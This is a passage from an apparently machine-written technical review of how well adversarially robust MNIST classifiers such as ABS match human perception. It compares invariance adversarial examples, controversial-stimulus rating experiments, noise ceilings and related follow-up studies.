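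None of these procedures uses the classifier under test. Tramèr and colleagues chose this approach mainly because human labels are expensive, and one set of labelled images could be used to test every model. It also makes the comparison fair in one respect, since nobody designed the images to exploit a weakness in ABS. However, the search favours images that are close to the original in pixels, and a model that classifies by pixel distance is likely to misclassify those.

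### How often people changed their answer

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the altered digit chose the same new digit. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Alteration | Made by | Share that changed people's label |
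|---|---|---|
| L0, median of 25 pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Contrast probably explains why the figure for hand-edited digits jumps from 26% at a limit of 0.3 to 88% at 0.4. With a limit of 0.3, an editor can dim an unwanted white stroke only to 0.7 and raise a new one only to 0.3, so the old stroke remains much brighter. With a limit of 0.4, the editor can bring them to 0.6 and 0.4, and with care can make the new shape dominate. So for most digits, a classifier should not ignore every change within a limit of 0.4. The median perturbation that fooled Binary ABS was larger, at 0.44.

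Some of the reported counts are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues write that people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 L0 images, agreed on the original for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. The text of the workshop version gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. For L-infinity at 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues report 14 changed images in the text but 21% in a table.

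Both papers also report sorting the images for testing models by the most common label, without the 70% rule. Most likely, 48 and 14 are the counts under the rule, and 55 and 21 are the counts by most common label. The models' scores support this, because an agreement of 80% is exactly 44 out of 55, but no whole number out of 48 rounds to 80%.

If so, people were divided on seven of the 55 L0 images and seven of the 21 L-infinity images, so for a third of the L-infinity set, the "correct" answer was just the most popular one. Each label also came from few people. Forty people each labelled 50 altered digits, making 2,000 judgements in total. If those judgements covered all three algorithm-made sets and the hand edits, each image received fewer than seven on average.

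### How often the models followed

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the models the altered images that people had labelled as a different digit, and counted how often each model gave the new label. The undefended model is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The sparse model defends against L0 attacks by cleaning up the image before classifying it. The last two columns show adversarially trained networks.

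| Altered digits | Undefended | ABS | Binary ABS | Sparse | Trained on L-infinity 0.3 | Trained on L2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (55 images) | 80% | 58% | 47% | 38% | 56% | 27% |
| L-infinity 0.3 (21 images) | 33% | 14% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| L-infinity 0.4 (37 images) | 51% | 18% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 19% |

All six models classify about 99% of unaltered digits correctly. On the altered digits, the undefended network agrees with people most often in every row. This is direct evidence against the claim that ABS sees digits more as people do. Unlike the pictures of minimal perturbations, this evidence comes from people who had no stake in the result.

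The L0 result is more solid than the L-infinity results. ABS agreed with people on 32 of 55 images, and the undefended network agreed with them on 44. The 95% confidence intervals barely overlap, at about 45% to 70% for ABS and 68% to 88% for the undefended network. The L-infinity result at 0.3 is much weaker because it rests on only 21 images. ABS agreed with people on three of them (14%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 35%) and the undefended network on seven (33%, roughly 17% to 55%). At 0.4 the gap is wider, with ABS agreeing on about seven of 37 images and the undefended network on 19, but both L-infinity sets come from the same 100 test digits and aren't independent evidence.

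Pixel distance can explain why ABS does so much worse on the L-infinity images. Suppose the decoder for the old digit can draw the original exactly, the decoder for the new digit can draw the target exactly, and the two drawings differ in *n* pixels that are black in one and white in the other. Moving each of these pixels a distance ε towards the target gives

$$\text{distance}^2\text{ to old}=n\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \text{distance}^2\text{ to new}=n\,(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

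At 0.3 these are 0.09*n* and 0.49*n*, and at 0.4 they are 0.16*n* and 0.36*n*. The old digit is closer both times, and it stays closer until ε reaches 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier would behave the same way. People seem to respond to whether a stroke is there, and a stroke at 40% brightness on a black background is easy to see. If the faint stroke closes the top of a 4, they may read a 9 well before the stroke reaches half brightness.

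The L0 changes are at full strength, so the altered image is close to a proper drawing of the new digit, and ABS recognises it more than half the time. ABS therefore seems to differ most from people when a change is faint but spread over a whole stroke, where it switches to the new digit too late.

The scores are also limited as evidence against ABS because they record only its top answer. When people are split on a digit, a model that gives about 48% to both the original label and the new one is doing well, even if the original comes out just ahead. ABS can represent this kind of uncertainty, but Tramèr and colleagues did not compare its probabilities with the shares of people who gave each label. The images are also a narrow sample, all of them deliberately close to an ordinary digit of another class. Human ratings of controversial stimuli, which cover a different part of image space, rank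 ABS above ordinary networks.

### Binary ABS and rounding

Binary ABS scores zero at 0.3 because its rounding step undoes nearly every change of that size. After rounding, the altered digit is practically identical to the original, so no classifier could tell them apart, however good its model of digits.

The rounding that makes Binary ABS so hard to fool with small L-infinity changes also erases those changes when they alter the digit people see. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a 1 and a 4 that look completely different to people but become the same image after rounding. With changes of up to 0.4, the model's label matches people's on three of 37 images, presumably because enough grey pixels at the edges of strokes cross the rounding threshold.

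Binary ABS's failure on these images is therefore weak evidence about analysis by synthesis, because any classifier behind the same rounding step would fail too. But plain ABS doesn't round, so rounding can't explain its failure. Rounding also doesn't explain why Binary ABS agrees with people on only 26 of the 55 L0 images, since those changes are large enough to cross the threshold.

### The baseline in the 2019 version

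In the workshop version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported the same 58% for ABS and 47% for Binary ABS on the L0 images, but a different score, 54%, for their undefended baseline network. This put ABS ahead by about two images. On the L-infinity images at 0.3, every model scored zero except one adversarially trained network, which got a single image right.

The 2020 paper, a year later, reported 80% and 33% for the undefended network, and three images instead of zero for ABS on the L-infinity set. It doesn't explain either change. The unchanged L0 scores for the defended models suggest that the images and labels were the same and only the baseline was new. If so, two undefended networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary digits differed by about 14 images out of 55, more than the difference between ABS and the better of the two.

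On the L0 images, one undefended network agreed with people more than ABS did and another didn't, so it is too strong to conclude that undefended networks in general do. Finding out which result is typical would require testing several undefended networks, trained separately.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) report another comparison in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on digits that Tramèr's group had altered by hand. Its labels matched people's on 80.0% of the digits, and on 57.9% after adversarial training. This makes the baseline's higher score seem less likely to be due to chance, although the test used different images and did not include ABS.

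### More robustness, less agreement

ABS and a ResNet-18 differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what causes a gap between them. For a more controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network against L-infinity changes of different sizes, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the changes in training, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. Training against L1 changes had the same effect on the L0 images.

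A network trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against ordinary attacks beyond that size, keeping only 6% accuracy at 0.3. Yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples of size 0.3 and above.

The most extreme case was a network by Huan Zhang and co-workers, with a mathematical proof that it keeps the right answer on at least 87% of test digits for every change up to 0.4. On all 100 of the algorithm's images at that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People changed their label on 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so the network did about as well as a program that never changes its answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when the change makes people see a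 different digit.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can learn to ignore changes this large and still classify ordinary digits well by using features that predict the label in MNIST but have little to do with what people look at. For example, 8s tend to have more bright pixels than other digits, so the number of pixels above 0.5 is a useful clue to an 8 in this dataset, and changes of 0.4 barely affect that number. The clue would be nearly worthless outside a tidy collection of centred digits.

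They also construct a small task in which this provably happens. The true label *z* is either +1 or −1. One feature equals *z*/2 and defines the label for people. A second feature, also +1 or −1, matches *z* in nearly all of the cleaned-up training data but only slightly more than half the time in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature resists any L-infinity change up to 0.99, while a change just above 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label. On the test data this classifier looks both accurate and extremely robust.

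If people know which features shouldn't matter, they can vary those features in training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, and the networks agreed with people more often than networks given only adversarial training. Those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

Rauter and colleagues tried training on invariance examples directly. They asked ten people to relabel 500 digits made by an algorithm, because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Training on these human-labelled examples together with ordinary adversarial examples gave 79% accuracy against ordinary attacks and 71% agreement with people on the hand-made digits. An undefended network had 0% accuracy against the attacks but 80% agreement, so even the best compromise lost some agreement with people.

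### Attacks aimed at one model

An undefended network would do less well on the images from Tramèr's group if an attacker had designed them to fool it. For example, if an 8 has been altered so that both people and the network read it as a 3, a further, nearly invisible change could push the network's answer back to 8, while people would still see a 3. The same attack should work on ABS, but it would usually need a bigger change. Under such attacks, the undefended network's 80% score would probably fall sharply, and ABS might score higher.

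Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, change one photograph step by step towards another. At each step they remove the part of the change that would alter the model's confidence, then make a small correction to restore any confidence lost. In one case they turned a goose into a Scottish terrier while a standard network remained highly confident that the image showed a goose. The method also worked on adversarially trained networks. These changes are far larger than the ones on MNIST, but they show that undefended networks have many invariance errors that a targeted search can find.

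*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) searched for large changes to an image that keep the model's answer, without steering the image toward any other class. On small colour photographs, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered images, while the model still classified all of them correctly with nearly full confidence. People mostly chose "cannot tell", so these aren't invariance adversarial examples by the definition above. Adversarial training gave no protection. On MNIST, a second network that Borji used as a stand-in for people still classified most images correctly, even after changes about as large as the digit itself.

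Other recent studies suggest that changes within the size limits used for testing can alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated from a small human study that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, even at the standard limit of 8/255 per pixel. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that both the model and most people took for a road after a change within the same limit. The usual scoring counts this as a failure of the model, although it gave the same answer as most people.

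Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) designed a training method for this problem in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. When a change is large enough that it may alter what people see, the method lets the network's prediction move partway towards the new class instead of forcing it to stay with the old one. The researchers had no human labels for these images and used the network's own predictions instead, so the method works only as well as those predictions already match people's judgements.

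## Human ratings of images on which two models disagree

To show that a model has misread an image, a researcher normally has to know the right answer. Once the image has changed enough to look like something else, only people can supply that answer, which is why Tramèr and colleagues needed human labels for their altered digits. Golan and colleagues searched for images that one model confidently classifies as, say, a 3 and another confidently classifies as a 7. At least one model must be wrong, so the search doesn't require the true label, and people's answers afterward will count against one model or both.

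An image on which two models disagree is called a controversial stimulus. Golan and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a special case, in which a model disagrees with the true label. The search for controversial stimuli doesn't assume that small changes preserve the true label, so it can go anywhere in image space instead of staying close to a test digit. The idea generalises Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli's 2008 method for comparing models of image quality. Their method alters an image to change one model's rating while keeping the other's fixed.

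### Scoring a disagreement

Suppose the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B as a 7. Let p_A(3) be the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 3. The score is the smallest of four numbers:

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(3),\;\;1-p_A(7),\;\;p_B(7),\;\;1-p_B(3)\,\}$$

The table applies it to three invented images.

| Image | p_A(3) | p_A(7) | p_B(7) | p_B(3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
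| A finds a 3, B finds a 7 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A finds both digits, B finds a 7 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| A and B both find a 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For the first image the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is the lowest of them, 0.8. The second image shows why the score needs four terms. Model A is confident of the 3 but also of the 7, so it doesn't really disagree with model B. Golan and colleagues accepted images with a score of at least 0.75.

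### A separate answer for each digit

A model can find two digits at once only if its probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, as they do with the usual softmax. People can see two digits in an image, or no digit at all. Golan and colleagues therefore replaced the softmax in every model with ten separate yes-or-no answers, each computed with a sigmoid function:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,s_y(x)+b)}}$$

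Here s_y(x) is the model's raw score for digit *y*. For each model, Golan and colleagues chose the slope *a* and intercept *b*, shared by all ten digits, that best fit the MNIST test images. This calibration corrects for the overconfidence typical of neural networks without changing which digit a model ranks highest.

For Gaussian KDE, the raw score is the logarithm of p(x|y), and the same is presumably true of ABS. The original ABS compares the ten likelihoods with each other and with the constant η. With separate sigmoids, the output for each digit depends only on that digit's likelihood. ABS therefore detects a 4 whenever the image is likely enough as a 4, however well the other nine digits fit.

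### Climbing from noise to a digit

The search begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. A plain minimum is awkward to climb, because at any moment only the lowest of the four terms affects it. Golan and colleagues climbed a smooth version instead:

$$\tilde c(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{-\alpha\,l_i(x)}$$

The l_i are the four terms before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities. The number α controls how strongly the search concentrates on the lowest term. For the first image in the table, the 0.8 gets about 48% of the weight when α is 1 and 99.9% when α is 10. Golan and colleagues set α to 1, then 10, then 100, so the search first improved all four terms and later concentrated on whichever was lowest.

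They also needed gradients, and considered an exact one impossible for ABS, although Danskin's theorem gives one wherever ABS's own search succeeds. For all nine models in the digit experiment, they estimated the gradient pixel by pixel, as Schott and colleagues had done for ABS. They both raised and lowered each pixel, so each estimate takes 1,568 evaluations. At first they changed each pixel by the full brightness range, comparing the pixel at white with the same pixel at black. Whenever the optimization stalled, they halved the change, down to 1/256. This method was slow, but it got stuck at poor solutions less often than ordinary gradient ascent, even for the networks that have exact gradients.

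Golan and colleagues recommend starting from noise because any recognisable feature in the finished image must then come from the models. Starting from noise also guards against gradient masking. If a model's gradients are masked, the search will not get from noise to a confident answer, so the image fails to reach the threshold and the model is not counted as robust. If an image scored below 0.85, they started again from new noise, up to five times.

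### Nine models and thirty people

The nine models belong to five families.

- **Feedforward networks.** Two are small convolutional networks of a standard type called VGG. One trained on MNIST alone. The other also trained on images that aren't digits, which made up four-fifths of its training set: digits with their pixels shuffled, digits scrambled in another way, letters that don't resemble digits, and patches of photographs.
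- **Recurrent networks.** These are a capsule network and a predictive coding network, which uses feedback connections to compare predictions with its input.
- **Adversarially trained networks.** One trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 and the other against L2 changes of up to 2.
- **A reconstruction readout.** This is the same trained capsule network, but it ignores the usual output. It redraws the image once from each digit's capsule and scores the digits by how closely the redrawings match.
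- **Generative classifiers.** These are ABS and Gaussian KDE.

Nine models make 36 pairs. For each pair, Golan and colleagues tried to make 90 images, one for every ordered choice of two different digits. They picked the 20 per pair with the highest total score, requiring each digit to be a target exactly twice for each model. Adding 100 ordinary test digits gave 820 images.

Thirty people recruited online rated all 820 images, each person in a different random order. For each image, they rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ten ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, and participants received no feedback. Golan and colleagues discarded responses faster than a tenth of a second. They also showed 108 of the images twice to check for consistency, and found no reason to exclude anyone.

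### What the images looked like

Some of the results are visible without statistics. When both models were ordinary networks, the images were usually meaningless to people, yet the two networks confidently classified them as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7, which counts against both models. Images made with the recurrent networks had more structure but still contained few recognisable digits. Those made with the L2 adversarially trained network showed traces of digits, which tended to match that network's classification.

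When an ordinary or adversarially trained network disagreed with ABS, Gaussian KDE or the reconstruction readout, the image was nearly always a recognisable digit, and that digit matched the second model's classification. When two of those three models disagreed with each other, people's judgements most often matched ABS.

Of the 36 pairs, 15 consist of two of the six ordinary, recurrent and adversarially trained networks, and these contributed 300 images. Another 18 pairs, with 360 images, compare one of these networks with ABS, Gaussian KDE or the reconstruction readout. Only three pairs, with 60 images, compare two of those last three models with each other.

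### Correlation with each person

Golan and colleagues scored every model on all the images, including those that they had made for other pairs. With 820 images and ten digits, each person gave 8,200 ratings, and each model gave 8,200 matching probabilities. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

$$r(M,s)=\frac{\sum_{x,y}\big(p_s(y\mid x)-\bar p_s\big)\big(p_M(y\mid x)-\bar p_M\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}\big(p_s(y\mid x)-\bar p_s\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}\big(p_M(y\mid x)-\bar p_M\big)^2}}$$

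Here p_s is person *s*'s rating, p_M is the model's probability, and the bars mark averages over all 8,200. A model's final score is its average correlation with the 30 people. Because correlation ignores overall level and spread, the ratings of someone who never goes above 75% can still correlate perfectly with the probabilities of a model that often reaches 100%. The score counts agreement that a digit is absent as well as agreement that it is present.

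No model could reach a correlation of 1 with everyone's ratings, because people differ from one another and are not perfectly consistent. The noise ceiling is the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could reach. Golan and colleagues estimated a lower and an upper bound on it.

For the lower bound, they predicted each person's ratings from the average ratings of the other 29. A perfect model of the average person should do at least this well, since an average of 29 people still contains some chance variation. For the upper bound, they looked for the 8,200 numbers that correlate best, on average, with all 30 people's ratings. This bound is slightly too high, because the numbers also fit the chance variation in those ratings.

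When no ratings are missing, the upper bound has a simple solution. Shift and scale each person's ratings so that they average zero and form a vector u_i of length 1. The correlation between a person and a prediction *v* scaled in the same way is the dot product of the two vectors. The average over *n* people is the dot product of *v* with the mean vector, and it is largest when *v* points in the same direction as that mean. Its value is then the mean vector's length:

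$$\text{upper bound}=\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,\rho}{n}}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two people. If every two people correlate equally and use the scale alike, the lower bound has a similar formula:

$$\text{lower bound}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{1+(n-2)\,\rho}}$$

With 30 people and ρ = 0.6, the bounds are 0.77 and 0.78. With six people they would be 0.73 and 0.82, so a small group leaves much more doubt about how much a model could still improve.

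Golan and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether one model predicts human ratings better than another. They drew people and images at random, with replacement, to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, and counted how often the difference between the two models changed sign. Because they resampled both people and images, a significant result should hold for new people and for new images made in the same way. They corrected for 45 comparisons, one for each pair among the nine models and the prediction from other people.

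### The ranking

The table gives each model's average correlation with people, along with its error on the ordinary MNIST test set.

| Model | Test error | All 820 images | 720 controversial images | 100 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, reconstruction readout | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian KDE | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
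| Adversarially trained, L2 | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small VGG, with non-digits | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

ABS predicted people's ratings significantly better than any other model. Golan and colleagues list Gaussian KDE second, which is correct for the controversial images, but the reconstruction readout is slightly ahead of it across the full set of 820 images. The order of the models stayed similar when they refitted each model's slope and intercept to the human ratings, and when they measured squared error instead of correlation.

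Test accuracy did not predict a model's place in the ranking. The capsule network made the fewest errors on ordinary digits but ranked seventh, and Gaussian KDE ranked third despite making by far the most errors.

This is the best evidence so far that ABS resembles people. The ratings come from thirty people with no stake in the result, and the comparison includes other generative and adversarially trained models. But it tests a different claim from the ambiguity test. A controversial stimulus has to make both models confident, so it lies well inside the region that each model assigns to its digit. When ABS is one of the pair, the image shows what ABS classifies confidently as a 3, for example, but not where ABS becomes uncertain between a 3 and something else.

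### Checking simpler explanations

ABS has a separate network for each digit, which might help whether or not those networks are generative. Golan and colleagues trained ten copies of the small VGG, each to tell one digit from the other nine. The combined model had a test error of 0.64%. Images designed to make it disagree with the single VGG still didn't look like digits, while those designed to make it disagree with ABS looked like the digit ABS had detected. Golan and colleagues suspect that separate networks are a weakness of ABS, because they can't share features common to several digits.

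Another possibility is that the ordinary networks had been trained on too narrow a range of images, since people learn to read digits after years of looking at other things. Golan and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and trained linear classifiers to recognize digits from the features in each of its 13 convolutional layers. They again found ABS more human-like, and images designed to make two of these classifiers disagree didn't resemble digits.

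A lack of non-digit training examples may explain part of the ordinary networks' disadvantage. Training the small VGG on non-digits raised its correlation with human ratings of controversial images from 0.434 to 0.498, closing about a quarter of the gap to ABS. The network still classified images that were meaningless to people as digits, presumably because the search can always look for kinds of non-digit that the training set left out.

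Finally, they repeated the synthesis starting from real 3s, 7s and 8s instead of noise. Most of the images involving ABS ended up looking like the digit ABS classified them as, even when they started from a different one. But the images for pairs of ordinary networks still looked like the starting digit, because a tiny change was enough to switch both networks to the required answers.

Of the four controls, only the network with non-digit training was in the rating experiment. Golan and colleagues judged the other three by looking at the images, and two of these, the ImageNet features and the real starting digits, covered only 3s against 7s. The differences they describe are large, so judging by eye is probably less of a problem here than it was for the minimal perturbations, where the question was whether an image looked subtly ambiguous. Even so, the controls don't show how much each factor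 contributes.

### How far ABS still is from people

All nine models, including ABS, were far below the noise ceiling and significantly below its lower bound, so the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The gap was wider for controversial images than for ordinary digits.

On the 100 ordinary digits, ABS had a correlation of 0.779 with human ratings, lower than every model except Gaussian KDE. The other seven models scored between 0.887 and 0.921. The gap must come mostly from how confident ABS is, since people are nearly always certain about ordinary digits. Wrong answers can't be the main reason, because the L-infinity adversarially trained network makes more errors than ABS on the test set, yet it scored 0.890.

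The yes-or-no readout may explain part of the shortfall. An 8 in unusual handwriting can match all ten decoders poorly while still matching the decoder for 8s best. The original ABS compares the ten likelihoods, so it can still be fairly confident that the image is an 8. A separate sigmoid for each digit uses only that digit's likelihood, which is low for the 8. The reconstruction readout, which scored 0.912, partly corrects for this. Golan and colleagues divided its errors by the image's distance from the average digit to stop it from favouring blank images, and this also makes allowance for images that are hard to redraw. Comparing human ratings with ABS's original confidence rule would show how much of the shortfall comes from the readout.

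ABS's overall lead therefore depends on the mixture of images, 88% of which were controversial stimuli. Golan and colleagues resampled the images to simulate other mixtures and found that ABS beat the discriminative networks only when the vast majority were controversial stimuli. No particular mixture is the correct one, but a model that worked as people do would be at least as good as its rivals on all of them, and ABS is worse on some.

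### Credit for rejecting non-digits

A model can do well in this experiment by recognising that an image contains no digit. People see no digit in many of the 300 images from pairs of discriminative networks, so a model that rejects all ten digits will match their ratings. ABS is well suited to this, whereas only one of the discriminative networks was trained on non-digits.

A model that rejects meaningless patterns does resemble people in that respect, but this reveals little about where a 4 turns into a 9 for the model. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), including Golan himself, make this criticism of the earlier images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They regard unrecognisable images as a less direct test of category boundaries, because discriminative training teaches a model to tell classes apart from each other, not from everything else.

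The instructions can affect this too. In pilot runs for a companion experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, a few participants rated all ten categories at zero for every image that wasn't natural, so Golan and colleagues told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category. They describe no such instruction for the digits. If some participants rated the digits just as strictly, models that reject many images would have benefited.

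Judged by eye, ABS still did well when the images started from real digits, which answers part of the objection. The published ratings could be used to address more of it, by recalculating the correlations with only the images in which most people saw at least one digit. If ABS kept its lead, its rejection of non-digits could not fully explain that lead.

The results also depend on which models the search targets. Each model was a target for 160 of the 720 controversial images. An ordinary network's classification is easy to change, so when the network is paired with ABS, the search can fool it with almost invisible changes and use most of the visible ones to get the intended classification from ABS. The image then looks like the digit ABS reports. This is fair evidence against the ordinary network, which does give a confident wrong answer. The invariance adversarial examples were not aimed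 at either model, which may be why an undefended network did better than ABS on them.

### Density or synthesis

Gaussian KDE does no synthesis, but it predicted people's ratings of controversial images better than every model except ABS. It beat the small VGG by 0.187, about four-fifths of ABS's margin over the same model (0.237).

We would expect this if pixel distance explains most of the result. Estimating how likely an image is under each class may therefore matter more than finding the causes that would reproduce it. But Gaussian KDE predicted people's ratings poorly on ordinary digits and worst of all the models on CIFAR-10, which limits the argument.

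The two versions of the capsule network provide a cleaner comparison because they share the same trained network. Choosing the digit by the network's redrawings instead of its usual output raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566 and barely changed the result on ordinary digits. Checking an image against a synthesised one clearly helped, but this check also measures pixel distance, so the gain could come from synthesis or from comparing pixels. The L2 adversarially trained network, which does neither, reached 0.565.

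Golan and colleagues conclude that classifiers which learn the distribution of images are better models of human recognition, and this fits the digit data well. They also suggest that human recognition may include elements of generative inference. The ranking is not enough to support that suggestion, because Gaussian KDE comes so close to ABS.

### Testing kinds of model instead of single copies

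Each of the nine models was a single trained network. Two networks with the same design and training data can differ by chance, and the bootstrap doesn't account for this variation because it resamples people and images but not models. Golan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing several copies of each model, much as researchers test several people.

A later design does this while choosing the images. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, treat each model in turn as if it had produced the human data. A good set of images is one for which a second copy of that model, trained from a different random start, predicts the simulated data better than any rival does. In simplified form, they maximise

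$$U=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big(\psi_{m,m}-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi_{m,m'}\Big),\qquad f(d)=-e^{-10d}$$

Here p(m) is the prior probability that model *m* is the best one, and ψ_{m,m'} is how well model *m'* predicts data simulated from model *m*. The function *f* heavily penalises confusing one model with another. The penalty is 0.37 if the right model predicts better by 0.1, and 2.7 if it predicts worse by the same amount. Differences peculiar to one trained copy don't lower the penalty, because the second copy won't share them.

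They used this design to compare six networks with the same architecture but different training, as models of how similar people find two faces. When thirty people judged randomly chosen pairs of computer-generated faces, no network was clearly better than the others. Another 30 people judged pairs chosen with the new method, and one network did significantly better than the other five. It had been trained to infer the shape and texture settings that a graphics program had used to draw each face. A second set of pairs chosen with the new method gave the same result. Inferring the causes of an image resembles analysis by synthesis, although this network does it in a single pass without drawing anything. The network also had an advantage, because the test faces came from the same program as its training faces.

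Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) dealt with that advantage in a larger follow-up, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They collected judgements from 864 people on three kinds of faces. For computer-generated faces seen from varying angles, the network that infers causes shared first place with an autoencoder trained on photographs. For photorealistic faces, a discriminative network trained to identify people from photographs did best of the six models on the randomly chosen pairs. The type of training that best matches human judgements can therefore change with the type of image, so one ranking on one set of digits is a narrow basis for a general claim about generative models.

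The 2022 design's creators call controversial stimuli a "magnifying glass" for differences between models and advise against treating accuracy on them as an absolute benchmark. ABS's score of 0.671 is therefore evidence that it predicts people's ratings of these images better than the other eight models do, but it doesn't measure how human-like ABS is in general. An August 2026 review, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects this line of research to Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments by how much they are expected to reveal.

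### Keeping the images recognisable

Reznik and colleagues searched among the inputs to a pretrained image generator instead of among pixels, so every image contains something like an object. They made 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained photograph classifiers disagree, and 60 people chose between the two categories. When an image targeted a classifier, that classifier agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. On the same images, a participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

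Such images don't force every model down to chance. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 86% to 88% on images aimed at it, so a model that matched people could have scored well. The same four classifiers agreed with real people much more often on images that targeted other pairs, 65% to 72% of the time. The average correlations in the digit experiment combine both situations, with about three and a half untargeted controversial images for every targeted one. Reporting them separately would show how well ABS matches people on images designed to expose its mistakes.

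Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, returned to digits. They argue that earlier controversial images looked so unnatural that people often couldn't recognise them. They used a diffusion model of handwritten digits, steering it towards images that two classifiers label differently or that one classifier rates as equally likely to be either of two digits. Four hundred people named the digits. Excluding 154 who did badly on check trials left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

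An image counts as a success if at least 80% of answers name one of the two intended digits and each digit gets at least 10%. If one digit gets less than 10%, the image counts as biased. Successes and biased images together made up nearly 80% of the total. With about six answers per image, one dissenting answer is enough to turn a biased image into a success, so the success rate partly reflects slips and careless clicks.

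An ordinary network's uncertainty can be a poor match for people's. For a VGG network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement over it was only 0.08. The images were all meant to be difficult for classifiers, which narrows the range of uncertainty and lowers the correlation. After further training on the human answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, so a discriminative network can learn where people disagree if it has data about people. Fitting a separate network to each participant improved accuracy by about another five percentage points. A noise ceiling calculated for the average person therefore doesn't limit a model that makes different predictions for different people. Wei and colleagues tested five classifiers, but not ABS.

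Their method has a drawback for judging classifiers. The diffusion model was trained on real digits, so it produces digit-like images whichever classifier steers it, and people may find an image ambiguous because of the diffusion model rather than the classifier. A minimal perturbation is made without a diffusion model, so if it makes a 4 look halfway to a 9, the resemblance comes from the original digit and the classifier under test.

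## Asking people directly about minimal perturbations

The claim for ABS is about what people see in its minimally perturbed digits, so the obvious test is to show people those digits and record their answers. No known study has done this. Tramèr's group had people label altered digits and Golan's had people rate controversial stimuli, but both used other kinds of image. Several other experiments come close, and their strengths and mistakes can guide the design of the missing study.

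### Forced choices about altered digits

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early experiment with MNIST digits, some unaltered and others changed to fool a network. People answered whether each image was a digit and which digit it was. They called 97.4% of the unaltered images digits and named 95.3% correctly. For images with up to 14.29% of the pixels altered (112 pixels), the figures were 95% and 90%. Asking both questions helps separate illegible digits from misread ones. But the naming results show only how often people gave the original label, so we can't tell whether people who misread an altered image chose the digit that the network reported.

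Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, looked for this. They took 100 digits altered by the same method, all of which had fooled a standard convolutional network, and asked 200 people which digits the network had mistaken them for. People could not choose the original digit. The paper reports that 89% of people chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict, and that for 73% of the images, people chose it more often than chance would predict.

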